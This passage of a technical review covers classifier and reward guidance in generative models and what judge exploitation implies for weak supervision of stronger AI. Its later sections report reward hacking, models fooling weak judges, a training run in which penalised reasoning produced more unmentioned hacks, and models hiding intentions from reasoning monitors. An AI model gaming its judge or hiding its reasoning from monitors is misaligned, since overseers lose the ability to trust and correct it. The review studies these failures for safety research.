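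People noticed more of a difference. Kawar and colleagues generated 200 pairs of pictures, one with each classifier, using the same class and starting noise within each pair. They asked people which picture was more realistic and better matched the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier and 32.4% the ordinary one. Among people who chose a side, the majority preferred the robust classifier's picture in 61.5% of the pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

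A small change in FID is compatible with this preference. The loss of variety partly cancelled the gain in realism in FID, but raters saw one pair at a time and could not notice that loss. FID also doesn't measure whether each picture shows the class the user requested. Counting pairs by majority makes a modest preference look larger, since only 55.5% of the answers that chose a side favoured the robust classifier.

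The survey used the same unequal strengths, so raters might also have preferred the ordinary classifier's pictures at a strength of 1. Kawar and colleagues did not score the pictures with a held-out classifier. Their results support the claim that better gradients give somewhat better pictures, but are weak evidence about exploitation.

### A classifier trained only on clean images

Steering with a classifier that can't handle noise has a much larger effect. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, trained two small classifiers to recognize faces labelled female, one on clean photographs and one on noisy ones. On test photographs, the clean-trained classifier's accuracy had fallen to chance by a quarter of the way through the noising steps. When they steered with it, its gradients pushed the images too far off course for the generator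 to correct. The classifier's score stayed low, so this was over-steering rather than exploitation.

Two changes made the same classifier usable. First, at each step the researchers gave it an estimate of the finished picture instead of the noisy one:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε(x_t)) / √ᾱ_t

This is the noising formula solved for the clean picture, with the generator's noise prediction ε(x_t) in place of the true noise. The second change replaces each gradient g with a moving average that starts at zero, v ← 0.99 · v + 0.01 · g. The weights on past gradients add up to only 10% after 10 of the 400 steps and 63% after 100, so the unreliable early gradients have little effect.

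With both changes, the clean-trained classifier gave better pictures than the noise-trained one, as measured by FID against real photographs of women. On a set of artificial pictures of three kinds of ball, the share classified as baseballs rose from 30% to 91%, and FID against the set's own baseball pictures fell from 155 to 18.5. The percentages come from the steering classifier, so they can't show whether the generator exploited it. The fall in FID is better evidence because the network that computes it wasn't used for steering.

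Vaeth and colleagues also report that averaging made the gradients about as stable from one noise level to the next as those of the noise-trained classifier. But averaging would smooth any sequence of gradients, including useless ones.

### Steering at fewer steps

Dinh and colleagues suspected that calculating too many gradients lets a picture fit one particular classifier. Their method, Compress Guidance, calculates a gradient at only some steps and strengthens each one to make up for the skipped steps. In one ImageNet test, they steered at 35 of 250 steps. The sample pictures look better than those steered at every step, but they are shown without accuracy scores.

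Accuracy was measured on 64 by 64 pixel pictures with 50 guided steps. The twin in the table is a copy of the steering classifier with some further training.

| Steering | Steering classifier | Twin | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At all 250 steps | 90.8% | 62.5% | 34.2% |
| Compress Guidance, 50 steps | 91.2% | 64.2% | 34.9% |
| Early stopping, first 50 steps only | 63.1% | 55.2% | 33.6% |

Compress Guidance raises held-out accuracy by only 1.7 points for the twin and 0.7 for ResNet-152. It also raises the steering classifier's score, so 95% of the gap between that score and the twin's remains. Dinh and colleagues adjusted the guidance strength to give both sets of pictures similar recall, so a difference in variety probably doesn't explain the small gain.

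The early-stopping result is more informative about the cause, although Dinh and colleagues present it as a failed alternative. When the generator finished the pictures without guidance, the steering classifier's accuracy was 28 points lower than with guidance throughout, but the twin's was only 7 points lower. So only about a quarter of the steering classifier's gain from the later guidance carried over to a nearly identical classifier. The rest probably came from details specific to the steering classifier. Early-stopped pictures may also be more varied and so harder to recognize, but that should lower both scores.

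Compress Guidance also improved FID, from 6.40 to 5.91 for an unconditional generator at this size. For a generator that receives the class label, FID fell from 2.47 to 1.82 at the best setting. However, the researchers' earlier paper reports 2.02 for ordinary guidance of the same kind of generator, which would make the gain much smaller. Skipping steps also helped classifier-free guidance, with FID falling from 16.04 to 14.04 for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, with guidance at 8 of 50 steps. Classifier-free guidance has no separate classifier to exploit, so a better FID alone doesn't show that Compress Guidance reduces exploitation.

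### Letting related classes contribute

Progressive Guidance, an earlier method by Dinh and colleagues, changes the target instead of the number of steps. Ordinary guidance follows the gradient for one class, while this method follows a weighted sum over all classes:

s₁ · ∇ log p(1|x_t) + s₂ · ∇ log p(2|x_t) + …

The weights add up to 1, and the weighted sum moves the picture towards a state in which the classifier's probabilities match them. Early on, the weights are spread over many classes, and they then shift towards the requested class. In one example, leopard started with 0.22% of the weight, tiger with 0.16% and panther with 0.14%. Leopard's share rose to 36% by the middle of the process and 99% by the end. The starting weights come from using CLIP to compare ChatGPT's descriptions of the classes.

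The test for exploitation was the average accuracy of several separately trained image classifiers, which is stricter than testing with a copy of the steering classifier. With FID almost equal, average accuracy rose from 79.7% with ordinary guidance to 85.0% with Progressive Guidance. The comparison doesn't include the steering classifier's own score, so it's unclear whether the gap between that score and the average narrowed.

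Equal FID also doesn't guarantee equal variety. In the main results for this generator and picture size, Progressive Guidance raised precision from 0.81 to 0.85 and lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.49. Typical pictures are easier for any classifier to recognize, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from lost variety.

This method weakens the early push towards a single class, but the improvement also depends on information about which classes resemble each other. Starting with equal weights for all classes gave an FID of 16.39, worse than the 6.40 from ordinary guidance, while starting with weights based on CLIP gave 5.16.

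Late guidance can make the class easier for other classifiers to recognize, even if much of its effect in the early-stopping test was specific to one classifier. EDS, a technique from other researchers, strengthens guidance near the end of the process, where it normally fades. Adding it to ordinary guidance raised the average held-out accuracy to 83.3% and improved FID from 4.58 to 3.96.

### Filtering the gradient

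Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) wanted to alter a real picture just enough to change a classifier's answer, to show what the classifier responds to. An adversarial example would also change the answer but would explain nothing, so in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* they proposed removing suspicious parts of the gradient.

Their filter uses the classifier implied by a generator that works with and without labels. Let g be the steering classifier's gradient in one part of the picture and h the implied classifier's gradient there. The angle θ between them satisfies

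cos θ = (g · h) / (‖g‖ · ‖h‖)

If θ exceeds a chosen limit, the filter sets g to zero in that part. In *DocVCE*, Saifullah, Agne and colleagues (2025) applied the method to scanned documents with a limit of 45 degrees. They compared the gradients at every position of the generator's compressed version of the page, where each position has three numbers.

In three dimensions, a random direction lies within 45 degrees of a given one about 15% of the time. The filter would therefore keep even a useless classifier's gradient at about one position in seven, and the gradients it kept would on average push towards the class as the generator has learned it. The generator's implied classifier may therefore account for much of the filter's success. The filter also works only for attributes that the generator has already learned, and classifier-free guidance would be available for those too.

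Saifullah and colleagues saw adversarial results from unfiltered guidance in preliminary experiments, but all the methods in their main comparison use the filter, so the filter's contribution is unclear. For one classifier, their method changed 98.6% of documents to the requested class, with an average confidence of 99.8%. Both figures come from that classifier's own predictions, so adversarial examples could score just as well.

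In the comparison, a sampler without fresh noise often left unnatural marks on the page. Adding fresh noise at each step produced more realistic documents on two of the three collections. On the smallest collection, FID fell from 40 to 20 for one classifier, but on the largest it rose slightly, from 7.7 to 9.0. The researchers think the noise helps the generator correct its course after each push from the classifier.

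### Changing the generator's inputs instead of the picture

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, relied more heavily on the generator. They used Stable Diffusion with a sampler that adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise and the text inputs determine the picture. They adjusted both to raise a classifier's score, tracing the gradient back through every denoising step. The classifier's gradient never changes the picture directly, so the generator produces every candidate, though possibly from unusual inputs.

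Augustin and colleagues found that the generator strongly restrains adversarial changes. As a further safeguard, they took several random crops of the picture, added noise to each, and averaged the classifier's loss over them. This should weaken the effect of a fine pattern that fools the classifier only in one exact position. They show an example in which averaging concentrates the gradient on the object, but they don't measure how often it prevents a failure.

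In a user study, participants compared altered pictures from DiG-IN with those from an earlier method that used an adversarially trained classifier to restrain the gradient. They found 76% of DiG-IN's pictures realistic, compared with 40% of the earlier method's, and saw meaningful features of the requested class in 81% and 64%, respectively. The two methods also used different generators, so the study doesn't show which change made the difference.

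Realistic pictures can still exploit a classifier. In one test, researchers started from a photograph of a fireboat and increased a component of a classifier's internal features that is associated with great white sharks. The water's surface changed and no shark appeared, but the classifier predicted "great white shark". Cropping would not help much here, because most crops would still contain the water.

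They also searched for pictures that a CLIP-based classifier assigned to a class with high confidence and another classifier did not. The results included waffles labelled "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table labelled "wooden spoon". The CLIP-based classifier made the same mistakes on real photographs of these subjects. A strong generator can therefore rule out noise-like adversarial patterns, but the search can still find mistakes that the classifier makes on ordinary pictures.

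### Capping the score

A reward model's scores may have no upper limit, so one very large error can outweigh everything else. If every reward lies between 0 and a cap B, steering with p(x) · exp(w · r(x)) can't make any output more than e^(wB) times as likely as it was without steering, and the KL divergence can't exceed wB. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of this order and use B to control how far steering can go.

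Capping the classifier's scores can also remove the advantage of scores that are too high to trust. In the earlier example with three texts, the classifier scored a sincere review, A, at 0.90 and the word "great" repeated, C, at 0.999. If every score above 0.90 counts as 0.90, C stays 200 times rarer than A at any guidance strength. With a cap of 0.95, C still overtakes A, but at a strength of about 98 instead of 51. With a cap of 0.10, A and the neutral summary get the same score. Choosing the cap therefore requires knowing where the classifier stops being reliable, which can't be determined from its scores alone.

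Wang and colleagues report that a cap eased the exploitation they had found in reward-guided decoding, but they stress that a cap alone is not enough. They also derive the best reward to use under a cap, assuming that the reward model r measures the user's preferences exactly. It has only two levels:

- Answers with r above a threshold m get the full reward B.
- Answers with r below m get 0.

The threshold must equal the average r that the steered generator then achieves. In the example of a politically slanted generator, a cap of 3 and a strength of 1 raise the neutral answer's share to 69%, compared with 23% for the original reward.

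The assumption that r is exact matters. Suppose the rule treats the classifier's score in the three-text example as the user's true preference. As wB increases to about 8.8, A's share rises to 99.4%. Just beyond that, the threshold rises above A's score, only C gets the reward, and C's share jumps to 87%. The average classifier score is 0.90 on both sides of the jump, so it doesn't reveal the change.

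In practice, Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold from a sample of the generator's own answers and use a relaxed form of the rule. A small sample would probably not include C, so the estimated threshold would stay below A's score and C would remain rare, making the approximation safer than the exact rule. In their tests, GPT-4 rated answers produced with the shaped rewards at least as good as those from competing methods more than 66% of the time on average. That figure includes ties, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the cap from that of the threshold.

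### HedgeTune and the true score

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for the steering strength at which the true score peaks. For best-of-n, it looks for the n at which the derivative f′(n) from best-of-n theory is zero. This is easy to solve once r(u), the average true score at classifier rank u, is known. But the classifier can't supply r(u), so the user needs to have people or a better model judge a sample of outputs, or check the sample against known answers.

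The true score is hardest to estimate at the highest ranks. Suppose a better judge scores N randomly chosen, unsteered outputs. To estimate the true score at n, one weights each output by n·uⁿ⁻¹, which puts most of the weight on a few high-ranking outputs. The estimate is about as precise as an average of N(2n−1)/n² equally weighted outputs. For N = 1,000, that is 190 outputs at n = 10, but only 20 at n = 100 and 2 at n = 1,000. Ranking a much larger batch with the classifier and having the judge score extra outputs near the top would be more efficient.

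The judging is needed only once for a given generator, classifier and kind of prompt, so it takes far less judging than scoring every output with the better judge. The result still depends on the judge's accuracy. If GPT-4 supplies the scores treated as true, HedgeTune finds the peak of GPT-4's ratings, even if actual quality peaks elsewhere. HedgeTune also shares the limits of the best-of-n theory, so it can't be relied on for gradient guidance or when the true score has more than one peak.

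### Costs and tuning

The changes differ greatly in cost. The GPU hours in the table are for 50,000 ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels.

| Change | Main cost | What tuning requires |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier | Up to seven attack steps for each training batch; no extra cost during steering | Labelled images to train it; FID to choose the strength |
| Denoised estimate and averaged gradients | A gradient through the generator at every step, which needs much more memory | FID against real examples of the class |
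| Compress Guidance | Saves time: 259 GPU hours, against 336 for guidance at every step and 240 for none | FID and recall |
| Progressive Guidance | Descriptions of all classes; 341 GPU hours with or without it when combined with EDS | FID |
| Filtered gradients | Generator predictions with and without the label, as well as the classifier's gradient | A judge independent of the steered classifier, to choose the angle |
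| DiG-IN | Gradients through at least 20 denoising steps for every adjustment | A judge of whether the picture really shows the class |
| Reward cap | Little during steering; the threshold rule also needs a scored sample for each prompt | A judge that can tell where high rewards stop being reliable |
| HedgeTune | One judged sample for each setting | True scores, especially for high-ranking outputs |

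Only HedgeTune has the true score in its equation, but the other methods also need an outside measure to choose their settings. Adversarial training can improve the classifier using its existing labels, but it doesn't determine how strongly to steer. Tuning on the steering classifier's own score could be misleading. In the early-stopping test, that score fell by 28 points while the twin's fell by 7, so a user who saw only the first number would greatly overestimate the loss.

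For pictures, FID can often serve as the outside measure because it compares the results with real photographs, although it can miss pictures of the wrong class. Helpfulness in open-ended answers has no comparable reference set, so the user must rely on people or a stronger model to choose the guidance strength, the cap or n.

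## What this suggests about weak supervision of stronger models

For a model more capable than anyone who could check its work, there may be no better judge to help choose the guidance strength. Developers would then have to train or steer it using the approval of supervisors who miss some of its mistakes. The experiments on steering suggest an argument that this will go wrong:

1. Steering optimizes a generator's outputs against the score of a fixed, weak judge.
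2. Strong optimization finds outputs that the judge wrongly approves.
3. A person or small model supervising a more capable model is also a weak judge, and training optimizes the more capable model for that judge's approval.
4. So the supervisor's approval will come apart from the quality it stands for.

Steering works as described, but strong optimization doesn't always do harm. With best-of-n, the true score is certain to fall eventually only if the outputs the judge ranks highest are worse than those a milder search would choose, and the search reaches them. It is therefore too strong to say that even steering will do harm, and supervision differs from steering in ways that could make the problem milder or more serious.

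### How training finds a judge's errors

Steering affects each output separately, but the effects of training on a judge's scores accumulate over rounds. Suppose that each round multiplies an answer's probability by the judge's score, that ordinary answers score 0.5, and that one kind of flawed answer scores 1 but initially makes up only one in 10,000 answers. After one round, the flawed kind is about twice as common. After 10 rounds it makes up 9% of the answers, and after 14 rounds 62%. The number of rounds plays the same role here as guidance strength in the steering formula, so many mild rounds can add up to very strong steering.

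Training can reinforce an answer only if the model writes it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained language models for 300 steps, with 256 answers per step and a judge's approval as the only reward. In one test, the judge accepted every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. A model seeded with such answers began exploiting this error at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 of them. An unseeded model wrote only 5 such answers out of 76,800 and never began exploiting the error. As in best-of-n, an error does little harm while the generator almost never produces the output that triggers it.

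The kind of error a judge makes also matters, because the search can exploit wrong approvals, while wrong rejections only waste good answers. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how exploitable they are. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that wrong approvals made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 settings. When a judge with 4 billion parameters was paired with a 35-billion-parameter model, however, the two kinds of error were about equally common.

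People can't supply gradients, and reinforcement learning needs only scores, so evidence from image guidance, which relies on gradients, is less relevant to supervision than evidence from best-of-n and reward models. Optimizing against scores alone can still exploit the scorer, as it did in the molecule searches.

### Small models that improve larger ones

The argument treats a less capable supervisor as a bad judge, but a model that writes poor answers may still be good at telling better answers from worse ones. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, steered large language models with pairs of small ones. One model in each pair had been through training on preferences between answers, and the other had not. The score of an answer y is

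score(y) = log p_tuned(y) − log p_untuned(y)

The score is high when preference training made the small model more likely to write the answer. At each step of the search, the large model writes several continuations of a few partial answers, and the search keeps the ones that score highest. For the largest models, the search kept two partial answers, and the model wrote two 30-token continuations of each.

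The table shows how often each large model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and a correction for length. The small tuned 7-billion-parameter model won only 13.2% of the time when it wrote the answers itself.

| Large model | Unsteered | Best-of-n with the same score | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-2-70B chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% |
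| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3-70B Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% |

With 805 prompts, chance could account for part of any single gain. But the search raised the win rate of all five large models, and did so again with a second pair of small models. Two reward models also gave the steered answers higher scores. The judges were all models, so they may share a bias with the guide, but the results are still good evidence that a model that writes poorly can usefully guide a stronger one.

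The experiment didn't push the search until it failed. The search chooses among four continuations in each round, and the effects of these choices accumulate. A 300-token answer takes ten rounds, so the search tree has at most 2 · 2¹⁰ = 2,048 complete branches, each distributed like an ordinary answer from the large model. The search can therefore make an answer up to 2,048 times as likely as it is under the large model alone, compared with at most four times for best-of-4. Zhou and colleagues caution that a wider search or shorter pieces could lead to over-optimization. In a summarization test, the true score was highest at an intermediate piece length, so selecting more often eventually lowered the score, perhaps because very short extensions are hard to judge.

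They also ran a small experiment in which they trained two larger models to write positive film reviews, using the score from a pair of 124-million-parameter models. On new prompts, the larger models' true scores rose above that of the small tuned model. Training on a weak judge's score can therefore help, at least on a simple task and for a limited time.

Other researchers have made the weak model's job easier. In *ExpRL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter judge improved an 8-billion-parameter model when the judge could compare each answer with a correct solution. Without that solution its judgements were less reliable, and a 0.6-billion-parameter judge was unstable. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model writes a critique instead of a score, and the strong model uses it to revise its answer. This improved strong models both with fixed weights and with further training.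 A misleading critique could still do harm, but the strong model can disregard it more easily than a training procedure can filter out a bad score.

### Learning from weak labels

The best-known evidence for optimism is an OpenAI study by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those imperfect labels. They then measured how much of the large model's advantage survived:

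performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. In one test on photographs, the supervisor's accuracy was 56.6%, the student's was 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or about 42%.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Recovery was close to zero on chess puzzles with the weakest supervisors, and only about 10% when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The preference result matters most here because reward models learn the same task.

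The researchers improved the language results by also training the student on its own confident predictions:

loss = (1 − α) · (mismatch with the weak label) + α · (mismatch with the student's own rounded prediction)

This raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The weight α was at most 0.75.

These results don't refute the argument from steering, because they involve a different kind of optimization. The supervisor labelled a fixed set of examples, and nothing searched for examples it would get wrong. Random errors can be almost harmless in training labels but harmful in a score that a search maximizes. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, the errors averaged out and the student became much more accurate than its labels. In best-of-n, random errors in the scores don't average out, because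 picking the highest score favors samples whose scores are too high by chance (the winner's curse).

A milder version of the problem did appear when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as the student began to copy the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 5 percentage points of the gap on chatbot preferences and 15 on language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), likewise concludes that the strong model shouldn't train too long on weak labels. It adds that the weak model must be well calibrated, meaning its confidence should match how often it is right.

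Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, which is encouraging, but the trend may not last. Burns and colleagues point out that future models may be very good at predicting what people will say. To imitate this, they included the weak label in each question so that the student could repeat it. Average recovery on the language tasks fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and was only about 5% with the added confidence term.

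Burns and colleagues trained reward models on weak labels but didn't optimize a generator against them, which is the step most like steering. They listed that test as future work.

### More capable agents and flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying capability on flawed rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and a video game. Each of the nine proxy rewards they used left something out or weighted it wrongly. With five of the nine, more capable agents earned a lower true reward, and in four of those five cases the drop came suddenly as the agent's network grew.

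In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway with little disruption. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because the stopped car never arrived.

The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases that went wrong, so a judge that is usually right can still be a bad target for optimization. But whether some of the cases count as failures depends on what the true goal is. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk more, but Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital bills.

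These agents also learned their tasks from scratch, so a larger network could find behaviour that a smaller one might never discover. Pretrained language models, large or small, can probably already write many of the answers that fool a judge. This may help explain why a generator five times as large didn't over-optimize a fixed reward model any faster in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Newer evidence is also mixed. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that the trained model's size mattered in only some comparisons. Weaker judges from the same family led to faster exploitation, which agrees with an earlier study of judges weaker than the model in training.

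*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a clearer example of a weak judge failing. Models trained on scores from judges with 1.7 billion parameters eventually scored very highly with those judges, but a judge with about 120 billion parameters that wasn't used in training rated them lower and lower. When the training judges reasoned before giving a score, the larger judge's ratings peaked higher and fell less, but they still fell.

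A trained model may also learn to consider its judge. OpenAI reports an increase in what it calls "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone may be scoring or overseeing it. OpenAI says this isn't harmful in itself, but that a model would need such reasoning to get around its safeguards. The steering experiments can't provide evidence about this risk, because their generators have no way to learn about the classifier.

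### Errors that look right

A better generator can make crude failures very unlikely. The errors that remain are more plausible, like the waffles labelled "waffle iron", so they are also more likely to fool a second judge.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found this problem in a 12-billion-parameter model trained on its own judgements of its answers to arithmetic word problems. The table shows the results on 256 new problems before and after one round of training. The second judge belonged to a different model family and took no part in the training.

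| Run | Answers the training judge approved | Correct answers | Wrong answers the second judge approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% → 81% | 24% → 23% | 35% → 62% |
| 2 | 66% → 86% | 24% → 23% | 35% → 64% |
| 3 | 65% → 60% | 24% → 23% | 35% → 31% |
| 4 | 65% → 82% | 24% → 25% | not reported |
| 5 | 65% → 64% | 24% → 24% | not reported |

In three of the five runs, approval rose steeply while correctness hardly changed. In two of those three, the researchers consulted the second judge, which also approved far more wrong answers than before. Held-out classifiers had exposed the inflated score on steered ImageNet pictures, but anyone relying on the second judge in these two runs would have seen the same false improvement.

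Changing the judging procedure worked better than adding another opinion. When the second model first solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer, it approved only about 0.5% of wrong answers, and training against it didn't raise that rate. This prevented false progress, but correctness still didn't improve consistently. The method also requires a judge that can solve the problem, and a supervisor often can't when the model it supervises is much more capable.

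Most steering experiments keep the classifier fixed, but developers can retrain a judge, such as a reward model, when someone recognises a new error. If the reward model starts to favour repetitive answers, people can easily label some as bad and retrain it. But if the answers contain mistakes that people overlook, the new labels won't reflect those mistakes. Retraining can therefore bring a reward model closer to its human supervisors' judgement without correcting the errors in that judgement.

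### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, such as a shortcut that satisfies a test without solving the problem. Training can spoil this evidence. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that, during a training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

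Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 mentioned, there would have been 126 by the end, 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Hacking-related words fell by far more, 61%, perhaps because the model referred to the same shortcuts more briefly or in other terms. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement while hacking increased.

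In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the mentions, but not that it caused the rise in hacking. The run was also small, and Google didn't use it for any released model.

The accident supports a claim related to the argument from steering, that a sign of good behaviour becomes less trustworthy once training rewards the sign itself. It doesn't directly test the argument from steering, because it doesn't depend on the judge being weaker than the model. Other evidence on the related claim is less consistent. According to *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, earlier studies had conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning makes written reasoning less useful for monitoring.

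### Held-out judges and limited pressure

A weak judge can be more useful for checking a model than for training it. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *CoT Monitoring* that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by a more capable model, o3-mini, by reading its reasoning. Adding such a monitor to the training reward made models more capable and better behaved under light optimization, but with enough optimization they learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning. The blogger Zvi explains this result in *The Most Forbidden Technique* and draws a strict rule from it: never train on the signal used to detect misbehaviour.

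Developers can still optimize against a judge that they keep out of the reward. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good models and releases the one that a held-out judge scores highest. If the judge's errors are independent and Gaussian, the winner's score will be too high by 1.87 standard deviations on average. Repeatedly changing the training until the held-out score improves has a similar effect. A developer who needs a trustworthy final score should save one judge, or one set of problems, for a single use at the end. That judge should also work differently from the training judge, since using a judge from another model family wasn't enough in the arithmetic experiment.

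Limiting the optimization is sensible for supervision too, but a KL divergence that is safe for steering may not be safe for training. Distance from a trusted model is also an unreliable sign that something has gone wrong. Pan and colleagues tried to detect agents that had gone wrong by comparing their choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of their three detectors did worse than chance, or only slightly better, on at least one of five tasks.

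A developer can look for where the true score starts to fall on problems with known answers, then stop earlier on problems nobody can check. This assumes that the judge fails at about the same point on both. It may well fail sooner on harder problems, and the sudden failures in Pan and colleagues' simulations suggest that results from smaller models may give little warning.
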